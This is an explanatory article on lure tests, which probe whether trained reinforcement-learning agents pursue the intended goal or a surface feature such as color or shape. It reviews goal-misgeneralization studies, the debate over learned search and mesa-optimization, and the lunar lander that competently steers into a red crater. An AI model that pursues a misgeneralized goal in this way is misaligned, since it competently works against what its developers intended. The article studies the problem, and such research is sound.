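# Testing what trained agents pursue with lures that resemble the goal

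## What a lure test is and the question it is meant to answer

A lure test is an experiment on a trained AI agent. The experimenter places the agent in an environment with a lure, which is an object or location that shares a surface feature with the training goal, such as its color, shape or usual position, but brings no reward for the intended task. The experimenter then records how often the agent goes to the lure. Researchers run such tests because they can't tell from a high training score which features of the goal the agent's behavior depends on.

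Suppose a developer trains an agent to walk to a yellow star in mazes that contain no other object. After training, the agent reaches the star nearly every time. The developer then builds new mazes that each contain a yellow circle and a red star. If the agent walks to the circle in most of the new mazes, it responds more to color than to shape, and if it mostly walks to the red star, it responds more to shape. If it bumps into walls and reaches neither, the developer learns almost nothing about color or shape. The training score could not have distinguished an agent that follows color from one that follows shape, because going to stars, yellow things or yellow stars earned the same reward in every training maze.

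If the agent does walk to the circle, the network may simply be responding to yellow at each step, or it may have yellow things as its target and work out a route to them. The main difficulty in interpreting the results of a lure test is determining which of these the test can show.

An agent is a program that repeatedly receives an observation, such as an image of the maze, and outputs an action. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and in a deep-learning agent a neural network implements that rule. Reward is a number that the environment returns after an action. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that after training, the weights alone determine the agent's policy, and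 its output no longer depends on the training objective.

The training distribution is the range of environments that training draws on, with the probability of each. A lure test deliberately uses environments outside it. The training seed is the number that fixes the random choices in one training run. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) describes agents trained in small mazes, where the seed set the network's initial weights and the training levels. Changing only the seed could switch an agent's preference from an object of the goal's color to an object of the goal's shape. A result from a single trained agent may therefore reflect that particular run rather than the training method.

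### A wrong goal or a loss of competence

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues something other than the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations and defined the term using two reward functions. The agent is trained on the intended objective, R. In the new environment, it appears to optimize a different function, the behavioral objective R′, and earns little reward under R because it still acts capably toward R′. What the agent treats as its goal in the test is a misgeneralized target if it matched the intended goal in training but no longer does.

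In the star example, training did not determine whether the goal is any star or only yellow stars. The developer has to decide this before the test, or any result could be counted as a success. If any star counts, the red star is the goal and the yellow circle is a lure. If only yellow stars count, both objects are lures.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use a single agent to show how pursuing the wrong goal differs from losing competence. The agent had learned to visit colored spheres in a hidden order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its observations vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent avoided obstacles as well as before, but it followed the partner and kept accumulating negative reward. It scored worse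 than if it had done nothing or moved at random, which would usually have earned 0 or 1.

Their definition also requires the agent to be capable of the intended task in the test environment, a condition that Langosco and colleagues do not impose. They provisionally take "capable" to mean that the agent could be tuned to do the task well with little training compared with learning from scratch. In a lure test, an agent whose network barely detects red might walk to the yellow circle because it detects nothing else in the maze. Under this definition, whether that is a wrong goal or a defect of perception depends on how much retraining it would take to get the agent to go to red stars.

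Competence therefore has to be measured separately. Ramanauskas and Şimşek recorded which object each agent reached first and how long it took. In their five-by-five mazes, a trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach an object, and a random agent took 96. An agent that reaches the wrong object in about 4 steps is a candidate for goal misgeneralization, while one that takes about 96 has lost its competence, regardless of which object it reaches.

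Langosco and colleagues also offer a statistical criterion. It compares how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing one of many possible rewards with how probable it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary fixed rule. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and its paths are, on average, more probable under the reward-pursuing description. In a small gridworld, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that walked to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.0674 for a policy that had memorized one route and failed once its starting point moved. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. It also uses only the agent's paths, so networks with quite different internal mechanisms could receive the same high probability of goal pursuit.

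*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why training with a correct reward can leave a wrong goal in place. It sorts environments by whether they can expose a proxy goal, which is a goal that calls for much the same behavior as the true goal in most of training. In a non-distinguishing environment, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, so training there never penalizes an agent for pursuing the proxy. In a distinguishing environment, some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the true goal. A maze with a yellow circle and a red star is distinguishing if the developer wants stars.

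Suppose that distinguishing environments make up a fraction α of training, and that returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most α on average. If training stops within ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at that policy. With one distinguishing maze in a hundred, the loss is at most 0.01, which is easy to miss. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and experiments are needed to find out how often it does in real networks.

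### Search and feature-following

In the maze, the yellow circle might be two squares to the right of the agent, with a wall in between. The way around is one step left, two up, three right and two down. The straight-line distance to the circle, which ignores walls, is two squares. The path distance, which counts the steps around them, is eight.

Feature-following means choosing each move in direct response to visible features, without comparing routes. A network that has learned to step toward yellow pushes right, into the wall, and stays there. Internal search means computing and comparing possible action sequences inside the network before acting. A network that searches for a route to yellow things steps left, away from the circle, because the route that reaches it starts with a left step. Without the wall, both agents would walk straight to the circle, so a record of visits would show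 the same attraction for both.

Feature-following can look purposeful. *Malign Generalization Without Internal Search* (Barnett, 2020) describes a hypothetical lunar lander trained with landing pads that are always red. It might learn a short table of rules for firing its thrusters: one way if red ground lies to the left, the other way if it lies to the right, and both equally if it lies directly below. If the pad were blue and a crater were red, the lander would guide itself competently into the crater, even though nothing in the table ranks plans or predicts outcomes.

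Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. By this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and cannot be inferred from what it achieves. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without optimizing anything. In 2019 they expected learned search mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time.

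Direct evidence from a small network has since replaced that expectation. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. The researchers looked for this in an agent with no built-in planner that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets in which one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Simple classifiers trained on the network's internal activity could predict, square by square, where the agent would later push each box. In one level, the agent first planned an appealing but impossible route, then switched to a longer one that worked. Altering the internal plan changed what the agent did.

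*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) works out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. The network extends path segments forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a segment and erase its last steps, so that another route can take over. Wiping the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold these paths cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. So ordinary reward training can produce internal search, at least in a recurrent network (one that carries information from step to step) on a puzzle where shortsighted moves can lead to failure, but this doesn't show that any given maze agent searches internally.

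The difference matters most when the new environment is very unlike the old one. A searching agent with a misgeneralized target can work out routes to it that it never practiced, so if one corridor is closed, it takes another. A feature-follower tends to fail more locally, by stopping at a wall its rules do not cover or losing the lure once it is out of view. These failures can still be serious, as the red crater shows.

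Hubinger and colleagues give a rough argument about when training should favor search. Let N be the number of distinct situations in an environment, each of which needs its own policy. Let P be the total optimization that training can apply, x the optimization that the network performs for itself when it acts, and f(x) the part of P that training must spend to produce a network able to do that. The remainder of P has to spread over all N situations, while x goes in full to whichever situation the agent is in. Each situation therefore receives

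(P − f(x)) / N + x.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose P is 1,000 and producing a network that contributes x = 10 uses up 500 of it. With 10 situations, pure rule-learning supplies 100 to each, and the searching network supplies 60. With 1,000 situations, rule-learning supplies 1 to each, and the searching network supplies 10.5. Randomly generated mazes look more like the second case, which gives some reason to expect search in agents trained on them. But Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and it leaves out whether gradual weight changes can produce a search procedure at all.

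Barnett and Hubinger disagreed about how dangerous an agent could become without search. Barnett argued that an outer layer of fixed rules could call on very capable subroutines, some of which search, and still misfire because a rule picks out the wrong feature. Hubinger replied that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk probably need optimization, though he remained "pretty uncertain about that". Barnett also worried that a tool that looks for one well-defined objective inside the network would fail on an agent made of rules. Hubinger thought a fixed switch between simple objectives would be easy enough to interpret.

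### The proposals of 2019

The idea of a lure is older than the experiments. In June 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described what amounts to a color lure, though they didn't use that term. In their example, an agent trains in mazes where all the doors happen to be red, and it is rewarded for reaching a door. If the agent is then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, they wrote, it might reliably go to either the doors or the red objects.

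Mikulik's short note *2-D Robustness* (August 2019) distinguishes an agent's competence from its goal. Mikulik proposed describing robustness along two axes instead of one, with one axis for capabilities and the other for alignment with the intended objective. More robustness is then not always better, since an agent that becomes confused in a new situation may be preferable to one that competently pursues the wrong thing. Mikulik admitted that the two axes had no obvious measure. Commenters argued that anyone who assumes a clumsy planner is a perfect one will infer the wrong goal from its behavior. One of them answered that people can often tell incompetence from a wrong goal in practice, for instance by retraining the system a little and seeing what changes.

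*Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) proposed the general experimental design of training an agent where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well, then testing it where those objectives would lead to different behavior. In September of that year, Hubinger turned this into a maze proposal that includes the moved marker. The agent trains on small mazes with a green arrow at the end, then faces a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. It may fail to navigate, go to the end of the maze, or go to the arrow. In the last case, it would still be navigating well but pursuing the wrong goal.

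Readers noticed weak points in the proposal at once. The test changes the size of the maze as well as the position of the arrow, and one reader expected that in the larger maze the agent would simply fail more often than not. Another could not tell whether the designer wanted the agent to find the arrow or the exit. Hubinger also thought the network had to perform some internal search, since only then would it have an objective that could generalize wrongly. A critic objected that learned heuristics that look nothing like search can also carry over to new environments.

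Langosco and colleagues credit Hubinger for one of the maze tests they published in 2022, but they changed the design. They kept the cheese in one corner throughout training and then moved it, which made the corner the lure. They also ran a similar test in the video game CoinRun and another in which the agent chose between a yellow gem and a red line. They took no side in the dispute about search, writing that goal misgeneralization can occur without it and that their experiments did not address whether their agents had learned to search. Those agents used feedforward networks, which carry no information from one step to the next, and Hubinger and colleagues had thought search was more likely to develop in recurrent networks.

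## Stating the rival explanations before the test

A developer who sees an agent walk to a yellow circle might say that it follows surface features, or that it searches for a route to a target it has learned wrongly. Both explanations imply that the agent gives yellow more weight than the developer intended. They differ over how it gets to the circle. What the agent treats as its target and how it chooses its route are separate questions, and the answers can combine in four ways. Suppose that the developer wants the agent to go to stars of any color:

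| | Stars attract it most (intended) | Yellow things attract it most |
|---|---|---|
| **Search** | Works out a route to the red star | Works out a route to the yellow circle |
| **Feature-following** | Steps toward star shapes | Steps toward yellow |

If no wall blocks the way, both agents in the left column reach the red star, and both in the right column reach the yellow circle. A lure test therefore helps the developer identify an agent's column but gives little evidence about its row. For a feature-follower, "target" is shorthand for wherever its responses lead it, because its network doesn't have to represent a destination.

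The red-seeking lunar lander that Barnett imagined belongs in the lower right cell. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed belongs in the upper left, because it computes routes for moving the boxes to the rewarded squares.

Systems can also produce similar output by different procedures. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, improvised on a poem task for which earlier work had shown Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku planning ahead. Both models wrote valid poems. On programming tasks, Gemma planned in some cases and improvised in others, and the researchers found no clear rule for when it did each. Sometimes it planned toward a wrong answer, so evidence that a model is planning doesn't show that its target is right.

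### Two decision rules

To compare the explanations, the developer has to write each one precisely enough to predict moves. A simple way to start is to give each object x a value:

V(x) = w·φ(x)

Here φ(x) lists the object's features and w lists how strongly each feature attracts the agent. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. Suppose the first feature is 1 for yellow things and 0 for others, and the second is 1 for stars and 0 for others. With w = (0.9, 0.1), a yellow star has a value of 1.0, a yellow circle 0.9 and a red star 0.1. With w = (0.1, 0.9), the yellow star still has a value of 1.0, but the circle drops to 0.1 and the red star rises to 0.9. An agent that saw only yellow stars in training could have ended up with either set of weights. Another feature could record whether something is in the training place, so that the formula also covers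 lures that are locations.

The searcher heads for the object with the highest γ^d V(x) and takes the shortest route there. Here d is the path distance to the object, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant objects count for less.

The feature-follower takes whichever step most increases the value nearby, measured by straight-line distance. We can write this by giving each square s a score F(s), the sum of γ^e V(x) over all visible objects x, where e is the straight-line distance from s to x. The follower steps toward the neighboring square with the highest score, even if a wall blocks the way. The formula describes only the follower's responses, and a network could make the same moves through a fixed reaction to where yellow appears in the image, without scoring any squares.

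Suppose an agent is in an open room with a yellow circle four squares to its right and a red star four squares above it, and that γ is 0.9 and w is (0.9, 0.1). The searcher compares 0.59 for the circle with 0.07 for the star and goes right. The follower also goes right, because F is 0.72 one square to the right, 0.66 one square up, and lower in the other two directions. If the weights are (0.1, 0.9) instead, both agents go up. The two decision rules lead to the same choice under either set of weights, so a visit to the circle is evidence about w and hardly any evidence about which rule the agent uses.

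A single value per object can predict real agents' choices fairly well. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to go to colored shapes, then let each agent choose between pairs of objects. They fitted one score per object for each agent and used the difference between two scores to predict which object the agent would reach first more often. The prediction was right for 89.73% of the pairs held out from the fitting. Training did not require the agents to be this consistent on unfamiliar pairs. But either decision rule could produce such scores, because they reflect only where the agents went, not how they got there.

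### How far one visit shifts the odds

Suppose the developer starts out thinking that search and feature-following are equally likely. In open mazes, the developer expects a follower that values yellow to reach the circle 95% of the time, and a searcher with the same values to reach it 90% of the time. The agent goes to the circle. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is a feature-follower is now

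(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

The visit has moved the developer's probability from 0.50 to 0.51, but it can still be strong evidence about the agent's target. If an agent drawn mostly to yellow reaches the circle 90% of the time, one drawn mostly to stars does so 5% of the time, and the two explanations started out equally likely, the probability of yellow after the visit is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05), or about 0.95.

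Running more trials in the same kind of maze gives a better estimate of how often the agent reaches the circle, but the developer still can't tell which procedure produced that rate. If the agent reaches the circle in 20 mazes out of 20, the formula gives a probability of 0.75 for feature-following, and if it does so in 18, the probability is 0.40. But these results depend on the developer's made-up assumption that a follower succeeds 95% of the time and a searcher 90%. A slightly clumsy follower might manage 90% and a well-trained searcher 95%, which would change the results to 0.25 and 0.60. Mazes in which the shortest route to the lure begins with a step away from it are much more useful, because the two rules predict different moves there.

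The equal starting odds are an assumption too. Hubinger and colleagues give a rough argument for expecting search when an environment contains many distinct situations. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a forum post, argues against this because search uses computation and memory that the network could use to run a better policy. A program that searches for a policy may be shorter than one that contains the policy, but the post argues that training does not favor short programs strongly enough to make up for the extra computation and memory. The post allows that training might still favor other forms of optimization, such as feedback control.

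A developer convinced by the post might start with a probability of 0.80 for feature-following, and one convinced by Hubinger and colleagues with 0.20. With the original rates of 95% and 90%, a visit to the circle would move them to 0.81 and 0.21, so they would still disagree about the agent almost as much as before.

### Why the rules have to come first

If the developer waits for the results before writing down an explanation, some explanation will always fit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a strong version of this. They treat behavior as the product of a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. Even an observer who knows the policy perfectly can't work out both parts, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into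 that policy. One such planner simply outputs the policy regardless of the reward.

Their paper gives three pairs that fit any policy at all, including that of the agent walking to the circle:

- The planner ignores rewards and always outputs the agent's actual policy, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the agent in fact does and 0 for anything else.
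- The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the agent in fact does and 0 for anything else.

None of these explanations is sensible, yet each predicts every step the agent takes. Preferring simpler explanations does not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such pairs are close to the simplest that fit, and simpler than the explanations people would find reasonable. They were writing about inferring human preferences, but the proof doesn't depend on whose policy it is.

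They conclude that the observer has to make assumptions that no amount of observation can supply. In a lure test, those assumptions are the two decision rules. If the developer fixes them in advance, the agent's moves can be evidence for one and against the other. Even a good fit would not prove that the network computes anything like the winning rule, which is a reason to examine its internals as well. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioral tests with probes for goal-relevant information in a model's activations.

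In early 2023, before TurnTrout's team released its results on a maze agent trained to find cheese, *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* publicly asked readers to divide their confidence among three accounts of the network: it plans toward a single objective, it has several goals that different situations activate, or it is something stranger. Readers were also asked separately how likely it was that path distance and straight-line distance to the cheese would affect the agent's choice. One reader gave the single objective 0.5%. TurnTrout said the purpose was to reduce hindsight bias, and readers who had committed to numbers would find it harder to claim afterward that the result was obvious.

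### Partial attraction and changes of direction

Some records look like better evidence for feature-following. For example, the agent might go to the lure in only 60% of mazes, or set off toward it and turn back. One might think that an agent that had a target and could plan a route to it would go there every time.

The cheese agent is a real case of partial attraction. TurnTrout's team studied a version trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five region of the maze. When the cheese was placed anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes took it and sometimes went to the top-right corner. Peli and Alex, of the team, analyzed 5,239 mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The agent was more likely to take the cheese when the cheese was fewer steps from the decision square, and also when the cheese was closer to the corner in a straight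 line. Both effects were fairly smooth, with no sudden change in behavior at any distance.

Peli and Alex thought the pattern might support describing the network as a group of simple rules whose influence varies with the situation. If the agent gave the cheese and the corner fixed values and discounted them by the number of steps, straight-line distances should not have mattered. They were cautious, calling their statistics non-rigorous. They also sketched a planner that might produce the two main effects. It would gain value each turn from being near the corner and a fixed amount from the cheese, discount the future, and not know that taking the cheese ends the game. They doubted this planner would fit the numbers but thought it deserved a proper test.

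Partial attraction can have a simpler explanation. Take a searcher with w = (0.6, 0.4) and γ = 0.9, which values the yellow circle at 0.6 and the red star at 0.4. It goes to the circle unless the star is at least four steps closer. Across a batch of random mazes, it will visit each object some of the time, even though it plans perfectly and its values never change. Adding noise produces the same effect even when the objects are equally far away. If a searcher picked its destination at random using the logistic formula that Brown and Young use, it would go to an object whose score is higher by 1 in about 73% of mazes and to the other object in about 27%.

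Turning back counts equally against the exact searcher and the exact follower. A searcher with fixed values and no noise never changes its destination partway, because each step along the shortest route multiplies the discounted value of its chosen object by 1/γ. The same step brings it at most one step closer to any other object, so no other object's discounted value grows by a larger factor. The follower may drift between two objects before veering toward one, but as long as the objects stay in view, every step it completes raises F, so it can't return to a square it has left. A reversal therefore suggests noise, limited sight or changing values, any of which could affect either kind of agent.

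Searchers with limited resources do backtrack. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a planner that explores a limited, randomly drawn number of states, follows the most promising partial plan, and plans again when that runs out. It chooses which states to explore, with some randomness, by adding the length of the path so far to a quick estimate of the remaining distance. In one example, the agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors and has to double back for a key it passed up. In another, it uses its first key to get closer to the gem and can then never reach it. Its goal stays the same throughout both examples. If such a planner used straight-line distance as its estimate, that distance would affect its moves too, even though it searches.

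The Sokoban network also drops parts of a plan that run into obstacles. It had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and to get it to solve a 40-by-40 level, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend its paths by 1.4, which kept the longer paths stable. A developer who saw only the unmodified network fail on a large board could easily have mistaken it for a feature-follower.

### What a verdict of "agent" means

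The statistical criterion that Langosco and colleagues offered in 2022 seems to address the route question directly, since it gives the probability that a path came from an "agent". It builds on an idea from an earlier version of their paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), which counted a system as having an objective if describing it as pursuing that objective helps to predict what it does. They excluded the trivial objective of doing exactly what the policy does, which is close to the second of Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs. The 2022 version quantified this idea with a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018).

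In the device description of a path, a fixed rule maps what the system observes to an action. In the agent description, the system has one of a set of possible goals and makes a move that is optimal for that goal with probability 1 − ε, and another move otherwise. Averaging the path's probability over all the rules gives p_dev, its probability under the device description. Averaging over all the goals and values of ε gives p_agt, its probability under the agent description. With equal prior odds, the posterior probability of the agent description is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev).

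Langosco and colleagues applied this to four kinds of path in a 20-by-20 gridworld. In the two middle columns below, a lower number means that the description makes the path more probable:

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training place, path reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path goes to the training place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
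| Start moved, one route memorized | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, path reaches it | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The numbers distinguish an agent that goes competently to the wrong place from one that is lost, as they were meant to. They do not show that the agent in the second row searches. The researchers scripted these paths instead of taking them from a trained network, and the misgeneralizing path is the shortest route from a random starting point to the goal's old location. A program that searched for that route and a table that stored one arrow for every square would produce the same path, and both would score 0.9999. To apply the agent description, the analyst has to work out which moves are optimal, but the network might not do so.

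The set of devices is also narrow. In the gridworld, a device observes only whether the cell directly in front of it is empty, a wall, the start or the goal, so the set excludes a feature-follower that responds to a yellow circle across the room. In open space, that feature-follower would take a shortest route to the circle, and the calculation would very probably classify it as an agent.

Orseau and colleagues were formalizing the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanics and explaining it as a rational pursuer of goals. An agent in their sense need not search. Their example is the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, which plays at a high level even without the program's tree search. They call this network "entirely reactive". A mechanical description of it would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the description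 "it wants to win at the game of go" is short.

A "device" verdict is no more reliable as a sign that a system is following a feature. In one of their tests, a system moved at random for 100 steps, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.92 that it was a device. In another, the system headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. With a prior that allowed an agent's goals to change, the negative log probability was 30.3 for the agent description and 64.5 for the device description, so the verdict was "agent". When the agent had to keep one goal throughout, its figure rose to 92.1 and "device" became the better description. The path was the same in both cases, so the verdict depended on whether the analysts allowed an agent to change goals.

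### Wrong goals without search

Langosco and colleagues state that their work "does not demonstrate or address" mesa-optimization, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a model learning its own optimization process during training. Goal misgeneralization and mesa-optimization can each occur without the other. For example, a learned optimizer can have the right objective and still pursue it by means nobody wants. In a footnote, they add that the two ideas may merge under a broad enough definition of mesa-optimization. Citing their maze results as examples of learned search with a wrong goal therefore goes beyond what they claimed.

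Barnett used the red-seeking lander, which is steered by a table of rules, as an example of a wrong goal without search. The lander located the red ground correctly, but its designer did not want it to land there. Barnett thought that calling the lander mistaken about where the landing pad is projects human thinking onto it. Because the failure is not an error about the world, Barnett saw no reason to expect the agent to correct itself as it learned more.

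Hubinger replied that an agent made of such rules still has an objective, but one in pieces. Barnett answered with the example of a person told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One can invent a quantity that this person is maximizing, but it is more natural to describe the two instructions. Much of this dispute is about which description is more useful, and a lure test can't settle that because both predict that the lander will go to red ground.

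The dispute does affect how the developer writes down the explanations. Barnett allowed for agents whose fixed rules call on search routines. Such an agent might use one of those rules to pick out the yellow circle, then compute the shortest route to it. It searches by the definitions used here, because it compares routes before it moves, but the fault lies in the rule that chose the circle. With a better route-finder, it would still go to the wrong object. Hubinger was more concerned about an agent whose objective and optimization keep changing each other, as he thought happens in people. Neither decision rule describes such an agent, because both assume that w stays the same for the whole test.

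## Making lures that share the goal's color or shape

In the design behind the yellow circle and the red star, the agent trains on a goal that always has two features, then is offered two objects, each with a different one of those features. The design also works with image classifiers and robot arms, and psychologists used it on children long before anyone applied it to AI.

### An infant test for an artificial agent

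If an adult calls an unfamiliar object a "dax", infants tend to assume the word refers to the object's shape rather than its color, size or texture. Psychologists call this the shape bias. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), Hill, Clark and colleagues adapted a 1988 version of the infant experiment to a trained agent.

Their agent stood in a simulated 3D room with two rotating objects in front of it. It received 84 by 84 pixel color images and a one-word instruction, and it had to walk into the object that matched the word. It earned 10 points for touching the right object, lost 10 for touching the wrong one, and got nothing if it touched neither within 100 steps. Some words named colors and others named shapes. But "dax" always went with a black pencil, and the agent never saw black objects or pencils at any other time. It could therefore earn full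 reward by taking "dax" to mean black, pencil, or both.

In the test, the agent heard "dax" and faced a blue pencil and a black fork. It had seen neither blue things nor forks in training, so it could not have associated either with reward. Hill and colleagues scored each choice of the pencil as +10 and each choice of the fork as −10, then averaged over 1,000 test episodes. An agent that always picked one of the two, and picked the pencil 75% of the time, would score 5.

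The result depended on which other words the agent had learned. After training on eight color words and no shape words, it strongly preferred the black fork. With eight of each, it still chose by color. It chose by shape only after training on 20 shape words and no color words. Hill and colleagues suggested that the agent favored color when trained on eight of each because it receives color directly in the pixel values but has to learn to extract shape.

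The third vocabulary added shape words and removed color words, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered. The paper also reports only the best 5 of 16 training runs, which would hide much of any variation between runs. But the experiment does show that a network's design need not fix its preference for color, because the same design produced a preference for color or for shape depending on what else the agent had to learn.

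### The yellow gem and the red line

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in mazes, placing the line randomly so that its location would not help identify it. To test whether the agent pursued color or shape, they then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time, based on 102 trials, and occasionally got stuck in a corner. The 89% excludes cases in which the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

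With 102 trials, sampling error alone allows for a true rate between about 82% and 94%, so the agent was clearly not choosing at random. The natural conclusion is that it had learned to go to yellow things. Langosco and colleagues noted that this is goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to collect lines.

When Ramanauskas and Şimşek set out to reproduce the result, they found that the images given to the agent were often missing the line or the gem. The software draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In the largest mazes, which are 25 squares wide, each square ends up two or three pixels across. In a sample of 100 mazes, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time, although a person could see both objects in every full-size picture.

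To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose that the two objects disappear independently of each other. The agent then sees both in 40% of mazes, only the gem in 40%, only the line in 10%, and neither in 10%. An agent with no preference, which goes to the only object it can see and picks at random when it sees both or neither, would reach the gem in 65% of mazes. An agent that always goes to the gem when it is visible would reach it in 85%. The observed 89% still suggests a real preference for the gem, but the agent would have had to choose between color and shape in only 40% of mazes.

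The objects' colors were also flawed, since the gem and the original line were slightly different shades of yellow and the red line had a few yellow pixels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek thought the agent might also have learned a fallback, such as following the left wall, because the goal had often been invisible in training too.

They redrew the lines and gems in pure colors, with each color channel either fully on or fully off. They fixed the mazes at five by five squares and removed dead ends, so that the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Touching either object ended the episode. These changes cut a training run from about 40 hours of processor time to 40 minutes. They then trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes. However, a trained agent's route in these mazes averages only four steps, so a searcher and a feature-follower have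 little chance to behave differently.

### How one channel can look like a color preference

The first agent Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained in the new mazes again preferred the yellow gem to the red line. They then trained 100 agents on the yellow line, changing only the training seed, and tested each in the same 1,000 mazes. Most agents strongly preferred the gem to the red line, though several that still navigated well had no preference. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, some agents navigated much worse.

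If the agents had learned to go to yellow things, a green line should have attracted them no more than a red one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how the agent receives color. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is 255 in the red and green grids and 0 in the blue grid, so a network can find every yellow line in training using only the red grid or only the green one.

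To see what follows, we can use the formula V(x) = w·φ(x) and let φ(x) list what the agent receives, not what a person would call the color. The first three features are 1 if the object is lit in the red, green or blue channel and 0 otherwise. The fourth is 1 if the object is a line. Here are three agents with invented weights:

| Weights (red, green, blue, line) | Yellow line | Yellow gem | Red line | Green line |
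|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red channel: (0.8, 0, 0, 0.2) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Green channel: (0, 0.8, 0, 0.2) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Both channels: (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0.2) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

All three agents value the training goal equally, so they would earn the same reward in training. They also give the same weight to shape. The red-channel agent chooses the red line over the yellow gem, and a developer would record a preference for shape. The green-channel agent chooses the gem, which the developer would record as a preference for color. If the developer uses a green line instead, the red-channel agent takes the gem and the green-channel agent takes the line, so the recorded preferences would be reversed. The agent that uses both channels takes the gem each time, because the gem is lit in both and each line in only one.

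On a black background, the red line doesn't appear in the green channel. The gem is then the only object in the channel the green-channel agent relies on, so the agent walks to it without weighing color against shape. The green line looks exactly like the training goal in that channel.

Before testing the idea, Ramanauskas and Şimşek had to deal with the mazes' background pictures, whose colors are unevenly spread over the three channels. They suspected this unevenness was why the red and green lines had given such different results. When they trained 100 new agents with plain black backgrounds, the two results became much more alike. With gray backgrounds, which make the lines visible in all three channels, the difference disappeared, but more agents lost competence.

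They also offered the black-background agents a red line and a green line, which differ only in color. The agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference, as expected if they used both channels. If the channel explanation is right, agents that choose the green line over the red one should also choose the yellow gem over the red line, as the green-channel agent in the table does. A regression across the 100 agents supported this: an agent's choice between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often agents chose the gem (R² = 0.56).

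That is good evidence that channels matter, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a tighter relationship. Sampling error can't account for much of the remaining 44%, because testing on 1,000 mazes measures each agent's rate to within about three percentage points. Some agents probably did use shape. Agent-8894, for example, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that relied on the green channel alone would have chosen the gem over the red line. Weights of 0.1 on red, 0.2 on green, 0 on blue and 0.7 on line shape would produce the observed order, with values of 0.9 for the green line, 0.8 for the red line and 0.3 for the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek similarly guessed that this agent prefers green but gives more weight to the line shape. They inferred all of this from the agents' choices and did not examine the networks.

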